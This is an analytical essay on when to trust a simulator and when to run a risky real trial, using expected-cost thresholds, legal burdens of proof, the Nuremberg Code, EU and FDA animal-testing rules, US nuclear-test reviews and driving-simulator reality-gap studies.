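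Doctors face the same kind of choice when a diagnostic test carries its own risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth its risk only between the two. Treating a patient corresponds to switching the plant over, so the plant's two thresholds are probabilities of 82.9% and 98.9% that the new setting is safe.

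Both models simplify what a test can do. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the threshold approach leads to too little testing because it treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The plant's trial gives a temperature reading, so the engineers could choose a stricter limit. If the stricter limit caught 98% of dangerous settings but also failed 5% of safe ones, the expected cost of trying first would be 10.5 + 166.5*p*. That is below 50 until *p* reaches 23.7%, so the trial is worth running over a wider range when the engineers can choose the limit.

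### What each verdict requires

After a favourable verdict, *p* is the probability that the simulator is wrong about this setting, and a value of little more than 1% is enough to justify a trial. After an adverse verdict, *p* is the probability that the simulator is right, so the controller must be about 83% sure that the simulator is wrong before a trial is worthwhile, and about 99% sure before switching over without one.

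These figures supply the standards of proof that the necessity rule and the fidelity rule leave unspecified. The model supports a fidelity rule with a standard of 98.9% after a favourable verdict, and a necessity rule with a standard of 82.9% after an adverse one. Both standards are high because a runaway is twenty times as harmful as losing the savings, and neither depends on a general opinion about simulators.

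The controller can't determine where *p* lies from the simulator's accuracy alone. Even if the simulator correctly classifies 95% of dangerous settings and 95% of safe ones, the probability that a given verdict is right depends on what share of the settings engineers propose are dangerous.

| Share of proposed settings that are dangerous | *p* after a favourable verdict | *p* after an adverse verdict |
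|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% (act) | 16.1% (trial) |
| 10% | 0.6% (act) | 67.9% (abstain) |
| 30% | 2.2% (trial) | 89.1% (abstain) |

In the first row, the simulator's warnings are wrong 84% of the time, because so many settings are safe that its few false alarms outnumber the dangerous settings it catches. A trial after a warning is just about justified there. In the last row, even the same simulator's predictions that a setting is safe need to be confirmed by a trial.

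### When the trial itself is dangerous

So far we have assumed that a failed trial does a tenth of the harm of a full runaway, because operators are watching and the emergency cooling is ready. If these precautions worked less well, the range in which a trial is the best option would narrow at both ends.

| Harm in a trial of a dangerous setting | Try above | Abstain above | Certainty needed that a warning is wrong |
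|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 300 | 1.4% | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 695 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

When the harm reaches 695, the range vanishes. Above that, a trial is never the best option, and the controller should act if *p* is below 5% and abstain if it is above. Suppose the harm is 800 and the simulator's result is favourable. If the engineers' doubt about the simulator grows from 2% to 10%, the best choice changes from switching over to keeping the old setting. An engineer who argues that the simulator can't be trusted, so the change must be tested on the reactor, is assuming that a trial would do much less harm than the accident it is meant to prevent.

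A trial is also not worth its risk when abstaining does little harm. If the harm from keeping the old setting were only 10 instead of 50, a trial would never be the least harmful option, even with its own harm back at 100. The harm from abstaining may well be that low if the plant is only waiting for better evidence and can still adopt the new setting later.

### What the trial's result is worth

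In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard measured the value of information by how much it improves a decision, so a result that could not change the decision is worth nothing. Parikh and colleagues apply this principle to their vending machines, where a test's net value is its gain minus its price. If the existing data already determine the best policy, the gain is zero and the net value is negative.

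The plant's figures can be split in the same way. Without a trial, the controller's expected loss is the smaller of 1,000*p* and 50. If it could act on the trial's result without the trial's expense or harm, its expected loss would be 145*p*. The result is therefore worth min(1,000*p*, 50) − 145*p*, and the trial itself adds an expected loss of 8 + 100*p*.

When *p* is 5%, the result is worth 42.75 and the expected loss from running the trial is 13. The result is worth most here because without it the controller would have no reason to prefer acting to abstaining. The expected loss exceeds the result's value at 1% (9 against 8.55) and at 20% (28 against 21). Above about 34.5%, the result has no value, because even a clean trial would leave more than a 5% chance of danger and the controller would still abstain.

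This calculation treats an expected cost of 50 as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of 50. For people who also care about risk itself, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives two other measures, the expected increase in utility and the most that someone should pay for the information. Calculating either from the plant's figures requires knowing the owner's attitude to risk.

Some methods value information for its own sake. *Virtual vs. Real* (2017) describes a method that uses both a simulator and real experiments to find the best settings for a physical system. At each step, it compares how much each option would reveal about those settings, relative to the effort. The paper sets the simulator's effort 40% below that of the real system and reports needing fewer physical experiments than without simulation. This suits equipment that a bad experiment won't damage. But at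 the plant, a trial reveals most about whether the setting is dangerous when *p* is a little under one half. At that point, the result is worthless for the decision and the trial's expected harm is almost 50.

In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much experiments improved the decisions of AI agents. Each agent had to protect a simulated market from a crash, either by making indebted traders sell some of their holdings in advance or by posting a standing offer to buy. The team then simulated both choices and measured the agent's loss as how much worse its choice was than the better one. On 24 newly generated markets, the average loss of an agent called Luna fell from 8.9 to 3.8 when it could first experiment on a laboratory copy of the market. The reduction of 5.1 had a 95% interval of 1.0 to 9.5, so experimenting probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

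This is the gross value of the experiments. Lu and colleagues did not measure what the experiments cost, and nobody could be hurt because both the laboratory and the market were simulated. At the plant, the decision to run the trial depends on the harm it would do. The team also compared a laboratory in which the mix of trading strategies evolved, as it did in the target market, with one in which the mix stayed fixed. They did not establish that the more realistic laboratory was better. This doesn't prove that leaving out the evolution is harmless, but comparing the decisions each laboratory leads to is a direct way to check whether the omission matters.

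### Error costs in legal proof

Legal scholars have used the same reasoning to set standards of proof. John Kaplan proposed a rule for trials in 1968, which Koppl (2018) states as a comparison: convict if and only if the expected costs of acquittal exceed its expected benefits. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* shows, this means convicting when the probability of guilt is greater than

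1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i),

where *D*g is the cost of acquitting a guilty person and *D*i is the cost of convicting an innocent one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If convicting the innocent is ten times worse, it is about 91%.

The formula also covers the plant's choice between acting and abstaining, if we treat a dangerous setting as "guilty" and keeping the old setting as "convicting" it. Wrongly allowing a dangerous setting loses 950 more than abstaining, and wrongly forbidding a safe one loses 50. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 950/50), or 5%. The controller should forbid a setting that is more than 5% likely to be dangerous, even if it is probably safe, for the same reason that a court should acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. However, a court usually can't hold someone liable in proportion to the probability of guilt, and it can't try out a verdict first.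 The plant can do a trial run, and this third option splits the single threshold in two.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this approach fits some legal decisions much better than others. When a court punishes past conduct, its standard of proof also affects what people do in future. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones, and the best standard depends on how many of each it prevents. A regulator who licenses drivers or approves drugs decides whether a future act may go ahead. For such decisions, Kaplow recommends essentially the reasoning that doctors use. The regulator should consider how common harmful and harmless acts are, how strongly the evidence separates them, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The ordinary civil standard leaves out the harm from each mistake. For example, an examiner should be surer that a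 driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before giving them an ordinary licence.

High stakes alone don't justify a strict standard. As Kaplow points out, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change which side is greater. If every cost at the plant were ten times as high, the thresholds would still be 1.1% and 17.1%. They change only when one cost rises or falls relative to the others.

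Kaplow also says that in decisions about future conduct the default matters only for settling ties. By this reasoning, a controller that knows *p* and the costs doesn't need a burden of proof, because it can calculate the expected cost of every option. Requiring 98.9% certainty that a favourable verdict is right before skipping the trial is the same as requiring a trial whenever doubt reaches 1.1%. A burden of proof makes some difference when nobody knows the figures, or when the party who supplies them has an interest in the result.

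A rule can also change the figures it is based on. Kaplow notes that the standard for granting permission affects which applications people prepare. If the plant made approval easy, its engineers might propose bolder settings, a larger share of which would be dangerous. A favourable result from the same simulator would then be weaker evidence of safety than it was when the owner wrote the rule.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

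Engineers who doubt their simulator may have no figure for *p*, but they may not need a precise one to use the model. If they can say only that *p* is between 2% and 15%, a trial is the best option throughout that range. If their range runs from 0.5% to 30%, each of the three options is best in some part of it, so they can't use the model to choose between them.

Further checks can narrow the range. If the simulator's favourable verdicts have held up in 16 independent comparisons under the relevant conditions, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is just under 17.1%, the point below which a trial beats abstention. Getting the bound under 1.1%, where the controller can skip the trial, takes 282 such comparisons. Skipping a trial therefore requires far more evidence than justifying one, although the upper bound is a cautious substitute for *p*, not an estimate of it.

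A harder version of the objection is that the trial's detection rate may be as uncertain as the simulator. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, explain that information can never have a negative value for someone who minimises expected cost and knows the relevant probabilities, because they can always ignore it. For someone who knows the probabilities only in part, its value can be negative, depending on their attitude to the uncertainty.

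For example, let *p* be 4%, so that acting untested has an expected loss of 40, which is better than the loss of 50 from abstaining. A new sensor reads high or low with equal probability, but nobody knows which reading goes with danger, or whether either does. After either reading, the probability of danger could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. A controller that prepares for the worst case will assume 8% and abstain, so it would do better without the sensor. A controller that takes the middle of the range will still assume 4% and act, so the sensor doesn't make it worse off.

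This is a reason to be wary of worst-case reasoning, but it also shows that engineers should find out, before running a trial, how often the trial would miss a dangerous setting. They can partly check this, for instance by heating a known spot on the vessel wall and seeing whether the instruments register it.

### When the harm falls on other people

The model adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Kaplow's analysis does the same, weighing harm to third parties against the private benefit to whoever acts. An owner who counts only their own losses will get very different thresholds. If nine tenths of the harm from a runaway, in the trial or at full scale, falls on the plant's neighbours, the owner's expected loss is 100*p* from acting untested and 8 + 65*p* from trying first. The owner would then switch over untested if the probability of danger were below 22.9%, and would run a trial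 first if it were between 22.9% and 64.6%. In this example, leaving out the neighbours' losses changes the decision more than any likely improvement in the simulator would.

Including the neighbours' losses corrects this, but still lets the owner's energy savings outweigh an injury to someone who gets none of them. One response is to give such injuries extra weight. For example, counting the neighbours' harm twice lowers the thresholds from 1.1% and 17.1% to about 0.5% and 9.9%, so the controller would need a trial sooner and abstain sooner. Other people would object to weighing savings against injuries at all unless the neighbours had agreed to the risk. Tribe argued similarly in *Trial by Mathematics* that even if mathematical methods made court trials more accurate, they would conflict too deeply with other values for general use.

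The design of a trial affects who bears the harm. Parikh and colleagues point out that in a planned experiment, unlike in open-ended exploration, the operator knows in advance which machines could have losses. If the machines were reactors, the operator would at least know which nearby residents to warn.

### When one trial informs many decisions

A trial is worth more if its result applies elsewhere. Parikh and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that when a test reveals a better policy that the existing data could not, the gain from testing grows roughly in proportion to the number of units and the time remaining. A company with ten identical reactors, all due to switch over on the same day, would pay for the trial and suffer any harm from it only once. The expected costs would be 10,000*p* for acting untested, 8 + 1,550*p* for running a trial first, and 500 for abstaining. The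 trial would have the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 0.1% and 31.7%.

The lower threshold keeps falling as the company adds reactors, but the upper one never passes 34.5%, because beyond that point a clean result is too weak to change the decision. A more reliable trial would raise this limit, to about 84% if it caught 99% of dangerous settings. The gain also depends on the reactors being alike, which they may not be if deposits have built up in only some of the cooling jackets. It is smaller if the company would switch the reactors over one at a time, since a runaway at the first would stop it from switching the rest.

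When a trial's result will be used many times, the calculation can favor running the trial even if it could do severe harm. With ten reactors and a 5% chance of danger, the trial would be worth running even if its harm in a dangerous case were as high as 8,000, eight times the harm of an ordinary runaway. Ten sites would share the benefit while one bore the harm, so the objection about who bears the harm becomes stronger as the number of uses grows.

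Repetition also matters because, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out about Kaplan's rule, a procedure that gives reasonable answers case by case may have a bad effect on the system as a whole. Under the model, the controller should act without a trial when the chance of danger is 1%. If the controller did this with 100 different settings, the chance of at least one runaway would be 63%. This is still the lowest-cost policy if costs simply add up. But if a single runaway would close the plant, it would also destroy the savings from every later setting. A cost of 1,000 leaves out those savings, so the true threshold for acting without a trial is lower than 1.1%.

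## The case for making the real trial prove it is needed

Under the expected-cost model, a trial is the right choice whenever it has the lowest total loss, no matter who suffers that loss. Supporters of the necessity rule would add that, before anyone weighs the benefits of a dangerous trial, the party that wants to run it must show that no safer method would give the same knowledge. Versions of this condition appear in the rules on medical experiments, animal testing and nuclear weapons, though none is quite as strict as the necessity rule.

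### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A real trial can harm people who have not agreed to it.
2. Simulating the same action usually harms nobody.
3. It is wrong to harm people for knowledge that was available without harming them.
4. The party that wants the trial often gains from it, and usually knows most about the alternatives.
5. That party must therefore show that the knowledge cannot be had otherwise, and if it fails to show this, there should be no trial.

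The premise about needless harm separates this argument from the expected-cost calculation. Suppose a laboratory test could detect a dangerous cooling setting as reliably as a trial on the reactor, without hurting anyone, but would cost 15 instead of 8. Its expected cost is 15 + 145*p*, against 8 + 245*p* for the trial. If *p*, the probability of danger, is below 7%, the calculation favours the trial, although the neighbours then bear a risk so that the owner can save 7. The necessity rule requires the laboratory test at every probability. The premise doesn't specify how much more a harmless method can cost and still count as available.

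The premise about consent also applies to switching the plant over without a trial, because the neighbours haven't agreed to risk a full-scale runaway either. Suppose again that they bear nine tenths of the harm, and that the new setting has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Their expected loss is 45 if the controller acts untested, 9 if it runs a trial first and nothing if it leaves the valve alone. Lack of consent therefore counts against the trial only if the alternative is to leave the valve alone, as it usually is after an adverse verdict from the simulator. After a favourable verdict, banning the trial protects the neighbours only if the controller is also barred from relying on the simulator.

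Requiring every neighbour to agree is rarely practical, because one refusal would stop the trial. A regulator usually decides for them, which is not the same as consent. The necessity rule protects them less than a veto would, but it guarantees that nobody will expose them to danger to learn what a safer method could have revealed.

Self-interest is a good reason to make a party produce evidence, but the self-interested party isn't always the one that wants the trial. According to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a typical programme to develop a monoclonal antibody (a laboratory-made protein that binds to one target in the body) uses 144 primates, which now cost up to $50,000 each. The total can reach $7.2 million, so a drug company has a financial reason to call a substitute adequate. The owner of the plant may also gain more from skipping the trial than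 from running it.

### Experiments on people

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and set out conditions for permissible experiments on human beings. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) notes in its preamble that defenders of human experiments justify them by results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The judges made this defence a requirement in the second principle, under which an experiment should yield fruitful results for the good of society that no other method could provide, and should not be "random and unnecessary in nature".

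The Code's first principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is absolutely essential, so an investigator may not experiment on an unwilling person however valuable the knowledge would be. The Code applies its necessity requirement even to people who have consented, because a willing volunteer still should not run a risk that serves no purpose. The premise about needless harm is enough to support this requirement.

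Even informed consent depends on a prediction. Investigators must tell volunteers about the hazards they can reasonably expect, and under the Code's third principle, they should base the experiment on earlier results from animals. The animals serve as a simulator, and if their results don't predict the effects on people, the volunteers consent based on a wrong estimate of the risk.

This happened in 2006 with TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. According to the FDA's report, researchers had given it to monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose and seen no adverse effects. Six healthy volunteers then received it, and within minutes all of them had a life-threatening immune reaction that led to multiple organ failure. The antibody's target works differently in people and in monkeys. Anyone who volunteered because of the monkey results had agreed to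 a far smaller risk than the one they faced. But the small real trial also exposed the simulator's error before doctors could give the drug to thousands of patients.

*The Nuremberg Code* gives everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment a personal duty to ascertain the quality of the subject's consent, which they may not delegate with impunity. It is much vaguer about necessity. The investigator presumably has to show that no other method would do, but the Code does not specify who must be convinced or how strong the evidence has to be. If the investigator can't show this, the experiment is impermissible, but the Code creates no body to stop it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, none of the specific findings against the Nuremberg defendants mentioned the Code, and it informed many later ethics statements but did not enter American or German national law.

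The circularity objection applies here too, because a researcher may be unable to prove that an animal model misleads until someone has given the drug to people. The Code's wording greatly weakens this objection, because "unprocurable" means that other methods can't supply the knowledge, not that they have supplied a wrong answer. A researcher who doesn't yet know whether an antibody is dangerous could still show that a monkey study can't settle how it affects people, because its target works differently in the two species. Under the strict necessity rule, the same researcher would have to prove that a material gap exists.

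This difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Code, unlike the strict rule, doubt that no other method can resolve is a reason the trial is necessary. If necessity were the only condition, such doubt would be enough to justify an experiment, so the consent requirement has to provide much of the protection.

### Animal testing in the European Union

Animals cannot consent, so the law has to protect them in other ways. An animal experiment is unusual because it is both a simulator and a real trial. Researchers use it to predict what a drug would do to patients, but the harm to the animal is real. Using a test on human cells or a computer model instead replaces one simulator of the patient with another.

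The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* sets two different tests for replacing animal procedures with other methods. Article 4 requires member states to ensure that researchers use a "scientifically satisfactory" method without live animals wherever possible. Article 13 requires them to prevent an animal procedure if EU legislation recognises another method of obtaining the same result. If no such method exists, researchers must choose the procedure that best meets several requirements, including using as few animals as possible.

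To get their projects authorised, researchers must satisfy a competent authority, a body that an EU member state designates to carry out the Directive's obligations. If the authority finds that a recognised alternative would give the result sought, the animal procedure may not go ahead. If it finds no satisfactory alternative, the procedure has passed the necessity test but must still meet the Directive's other conditions.

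The Directive also requires a substitute to be scientifically satisfactory or recognised in EU legislation before it can replace the animals. Suppose a cell test for birth defects performs well in three laboratories and badly in a fourth, and no EU legislation recognises it. Article 13 doesn't stop the animal experiment. Article 4 stops it only if the cell test is scientifically satisfactory, and it doesn't specify which side prevails when scientists disagree about that. In practice, a law that reads like a necessity rule may let the experiment go ahead because nobody has shown that the alternative is faithful.

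The reason for this leniency is in the Directive's recitals, where the European Union sets full replacement of live animals as the final goal but accepts that using them is still necessary to protect human and animal health and the environment. If regulators accepted a poor substitute, they would spare the animals but might leave a dangerous chemical on the market. A strict rule that the experiment must be necessary would be hard to defend if the substitute did not have to be valid.

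Another worry is that an outdated method may stay in use. Under the Directive, an authorisation for an animal experiment can last up to five years, but *Implementation of alternatives during the course of an authorised project* explains that researchers must stop using the animal method as soon as a replacement becomes available. The experiment then no longer counts as necessary, even though the authorisation has not expired. It is harder to deal with a recognised cell test that researchers come to doubt, because Article 13 continues to block the animal experiment until the legislation changes. Regularly reviewing the accepted substitutes using patient data would reduce this problem without breaking the ban.

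### The American route

American drug law gives developers permission, whereas the EU imposes a duty. ChemDiv's *FDA phasing out animal testing in preclinical safety studies* explains that Congress clarified in the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 of 2022 that developers may use data from certain alternatives to animal tests. The Act did not require anyone to prove that an animal test was necessary, and it left some uncertainty about what regulators expected. The campaigners Amundson and Block (2025) say they petitioned the FDA in 2024 to state in its regulations and guidance that it does not require animal testing.

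In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a plan for replacing animal tests step by step with "scientifically validated" alternatives, such as computer models and organ-on-a-chip systems, which are small devices containing living human cells. Gibson Dunn's *FDA’s Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies* calls this a significant departure from decades of practice, in which companies typically tested a drug on several species before giving it to people. The FDA aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, according to JD Supra's *FDA announces plan to phase out animal testing requirement* (2025).

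The FDA took a further step in March 2026, when it published draft guidance with four principles for judging an alternative:

- the developer defines the regulatory purpose for which it will use the method;
- the developer demonstrates how the method assesses toxicity in humans;
- robust protocols establish scientific confidence in the method;
- the method is good enough to support the regulator's decision.

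In its 2026 report, the FDA claims that this shifts the burden, and it describes human-relevant methods as the new default. Developers used to have to prove that an alternative was acceptable, and now they have to demonstrate that it meets the validation principles. But in both cases the developer has to convince the agency, and a developer who fails still needs other evidence of safety, which will often come from animals. The guidance makes the standard clearer without moving the burden of persuasion, and nobody has to show that the animal study is needed.

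The FDA has changed the default more clearly for one kind of study. Developers of monoclonal antibodies outside cancer treatment used to test them on primates for six months. Under draft guidance from December 2025, a three-month study is enough if they supplement it with a risk assessment that combines several sources of evidence. In some cases they don't need to test on primates at all.

One argument for replacing animal tests is that they predict human outcomes badly. According to the FDA's report, over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines drugs that were harmful with drugs that didn't work. It also leaves out drugs that companies abandoned for being toxic to animals. To know how often animal tests miss a danger, one would have to count the harmful drugs that passed them.

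The way regulators collect evidence about the alternatives can also mislead them. JD Supra reports that the FDA encourages companies to submit results from alternative methods alongside their animal data, which builds up a record without additional trials. But if regulators score an alternative by how well it agrees with the animal results, they will favor methods that repeat the animal tests' errors. A human-cell test that had warned about TGN1412 would have scored worse for disagreeing with the monkey results, even though it was right. Regulators should instead compare an alternative's results with what later happened to people.

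The TGN1412 disaster led to such tests, which use human blood and immune cells, and the FDA presents them in its report as able to predict these reactions. Yet in the same passage the FDA cites a 2015 paper by Vessillier and colleagues whose title calls the whole-blood version "poorly predictive" for TGN1412. Using human material makes a test more relevant, but it doesn't prove that the test accurately reproduces what happens in people.

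A substitute that misses too many dangers can do more harm than the trial it replaces, because the additional accidents in use can outweigh the harm avoided in testing. The plant's trial misses 10% of dangerous settings. With the same losses as before, and ignoring the cost of running each test, a substitute that causes no harm during testing does better only if it misses fewer than about 20.5% of them.

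The comparison is harder for drugs, because skipping animal tests moves the harm from animals to patients, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. The risk of a bad exchange also depends on which harm the test is meant to detect. According to the FDA's report, validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation (allergic reactions of the skin) and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing foetus. A strict necessity rule could reasonably block animal tests for skin allergies today. But if regulators also blocked animal tests for birth defects because nobody had proved the available cell tests inadequate, they would be relying on unvalidated substitutes.

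### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in September 1992. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford University's security research centre CISAC, says the country instead relies on a programme of supercomputers and advanced technologies to keep its weapons safe and effective. The programme includes experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and its models can draw on data from the country's 1,030 past nuclear tests.

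The US law on reviewing nuclear weapons comes closest to a written burden of proof for a real trial. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the heads of the three national security laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for using the weapons in war, assess every type of weapon each year. By 1 December, each must report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, on whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem the assessment found. An official who thinks a test is necessary must identify the specific test and explain why other options are unavailable or would not resolve the problem.

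Officials must also list any tests that are not necessary but might have value. The necessity rule would exclude a test that was merely useful, whereas the expected-cost model does not distinguish between necessary and useful tests. Congress asked for information on both kinds of test and left the choice to political leaders.

The law also requires each laboratory head to state whether the scientific tools used in the assessment are an adequate substitute for a real test. Each must also set up a "red team", including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the findings. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that manages the stockpile, may appoint further teams to make independent calculations. But the law sets no standard of proof for "adequate" or "necessary", and because the submissions are classified, the public can't check the reasoning.

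This law does not forbid a test even if no official finds one necessary. It only requires the two secretaries to send the reports unchanged to the president by 1 February, with any comments of their own, and the president to forward them to Congress by 15 March. The burden of proof determines what the officials have to explain and does not limit what the president may order.

Repeating the review every year makes it less likely that an outdated simulator will stay in use unnoticed. Officials must report anything that hinders them from assessing the weapons accurately, so they can raise a doubt without first proving a material gap. They also have plenty of new data about the parts. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, told senators that his department conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests on the stockpile every year, as TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear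 testing* reports. (TASS is the Russian state news agency.)

This does not fully solve the problem. CNDP's *US Senate warns of China’s nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit* reports that, at the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed said the laboratory directors and the head of the NNSA had found no technical need for nuclear testing for 25 consecutive years. There were no explosions in those years to compare with the models, so the findings do not show that the models' predictions matched one. The weapons have also aged since 1992, so the old test data describe them as they were when newer. The strongest evidence comes from component tests and from outsiders who try to prove the assessment wrong, not from the length of the record.

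### The instruction to resume testing

On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason. Salem, a reporter for the trade publication *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, noted that Trump's meaning was unclear. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests then under discussion would be "system tests" without nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025).

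The government has since kept the possibility of testing open. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* quotes an internal NNSA document from February 2026 that included a plan to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. In March, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that officials had not discussed atmospheric tests and had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that he did not rule out underground explosions.

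Those responsible for the weapons did not say they needed a nuclear test. Admiral Richard Correll, commander of US Strategic Command, endorsed the latest certification that the weapons were safe and reliable, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. In May, Wright told senators that officials had again certified the stockpile using non-explosive testing, but added that the president might have "other reasons" for a nuclear test. In August, a State Department official argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

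None of these reasons concerns the quality of the simulations. A government that sets off a bomb to match a rival or send it a message isn't trying to learn whether its own weapons work. The annual review can show that a test isn't needed to learn that, but this is no objection to a test wanted for another purpose. The same would apply at the plant if the owner wanted a run at low flow to impress investors. A necessity rule can restrict such trials only if it also limits the purposes that may justify a dangerous action.

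The people who would bear the harm have no part in the decision. *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (Kimball, 2025) counts more than 500 past nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout downwind and across the globe. Nobody could have asked everyone affected for consent. Even a fully contained underground test could do harm through other governments' reactions. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would also resume testing and could use the results to catch up with American knowledge.

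Experiments can help a country that suspects a rival of secret nuclear tests learn how to detect them. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* explains that the team had prepared a large cavity about 300 metres down and used the blast to imitate some seismic features of a nuclear test. A chemical explosion can't show whether a warhead works, but it can provide data on the ground vibrations a hidden test would cause. The newspaper added that Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosive tests.

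## The case for making the simulator prove its fidelity

The fidelity rule is meant to protect people from actions that go ahead because a simulator wrongly showed them to be safe. The necessity rule doesn't address this danger, because it only protects people from unnecessary trials. Supporters of the fidelity rule argue that relying on a favourable result exposes people to the action at full scale. They add that the party relying on the simulator chose it and usually knows its weaknesses best, and that simulators differ from reality in important ways too often for anyone to presume that one is faithful. They conclude that the party relying on the simulator has to show that it is faithful for the action in question. If that party can't, the simulation alone does not settle the matter.

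### Exposure at full scale

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each making ten trips a day, and a software update has passed its simulator tests. Unknown to anyone, the update causes a crash once in every 1,000 trips. If the company installs it on every car overnight, it should expect about ten crashes on the first day. If it tries the update on five cars first, it should expect about one crash in 20 days. The trial could still hurt someone, but the company can withdraw the update after one crash, before the other 995 cars have it.

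As at the plant, this part of the argument applies only when the simulator's result is favourable, because a company that drops the update exposes nobody to a new danger. But if the update would have fixed a fault that is injuring people now, dropping it because of a false warning also does harm at full scale.

### Choosing the simulator that gives the right answer

A company that chooses its own simulator can partly determine the test result. Suppose five simulators are on the market and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a dangerous update. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator who sees only the simulator the company submitted can't tell how many others it tried. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who adjust a model until its results look sensible are also trying several simulators and keeping one. If the company has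 to show that its chosen simulator matches real data, a simulator that passed the update by luck is less likely to be accepted.

The claim about knowledge is weaker, because a company may buy its simulator from a supplier and know little about how it works. The company can still refuse to buy without evidence of fidelity, which people on the road can't demand because they have no contract with the supplier.

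### Failures that did not carry over between simulation and reality

Tests of automated driving provide some of the best evidence on how often simulators mislead, because researchers can run the same situation in a simulator and in the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of simulator error. A simulator can create false confidence by missing failures that happen in reality, or raise false alarms by showing failures that don't.

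Both happened in a single experiment. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small indoor car and a detailed simulation of the car and rooms. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and the other used separate modules to find obstacles with a depth sensor and then plan a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it, and a third course was in an unfamiliar room with a different floor and background.

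The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives through the real room while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
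| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation gave a false alarm about the camera system on the hard course. It gave false confidence about the camera system in the new room and the depth-sensor system on the hard course. The numbers are small. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a difference as large as the false alarm would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but differences as large as the other two would each occur about 8 to 10% of the time.

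For the depth-sensor system, the team could find the cause of the failures. When they bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions, neither the real car nor the simulated one failed in eight runs. The failures had been missed in simulation because the simulated measurements were cleaner than a real sensor provides, so the sensing error was a material gap for this decision. The simulator also had a large steering error. In separate tests, the simulated car turned left in a circle 45% too small. There is no sign that this error was material, since both cars finished every run once the planner had the obstacles' exact positions.

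Most research on driving simulators doesn't clearly separate how realistic a simulator is from how reliable its verdicts are. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them reported measurements from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring several groups doesn't show which differences change a test's verdict. So a simulator's images may look more realistic each year without anyone learning whether its verdicts have become more reliable.

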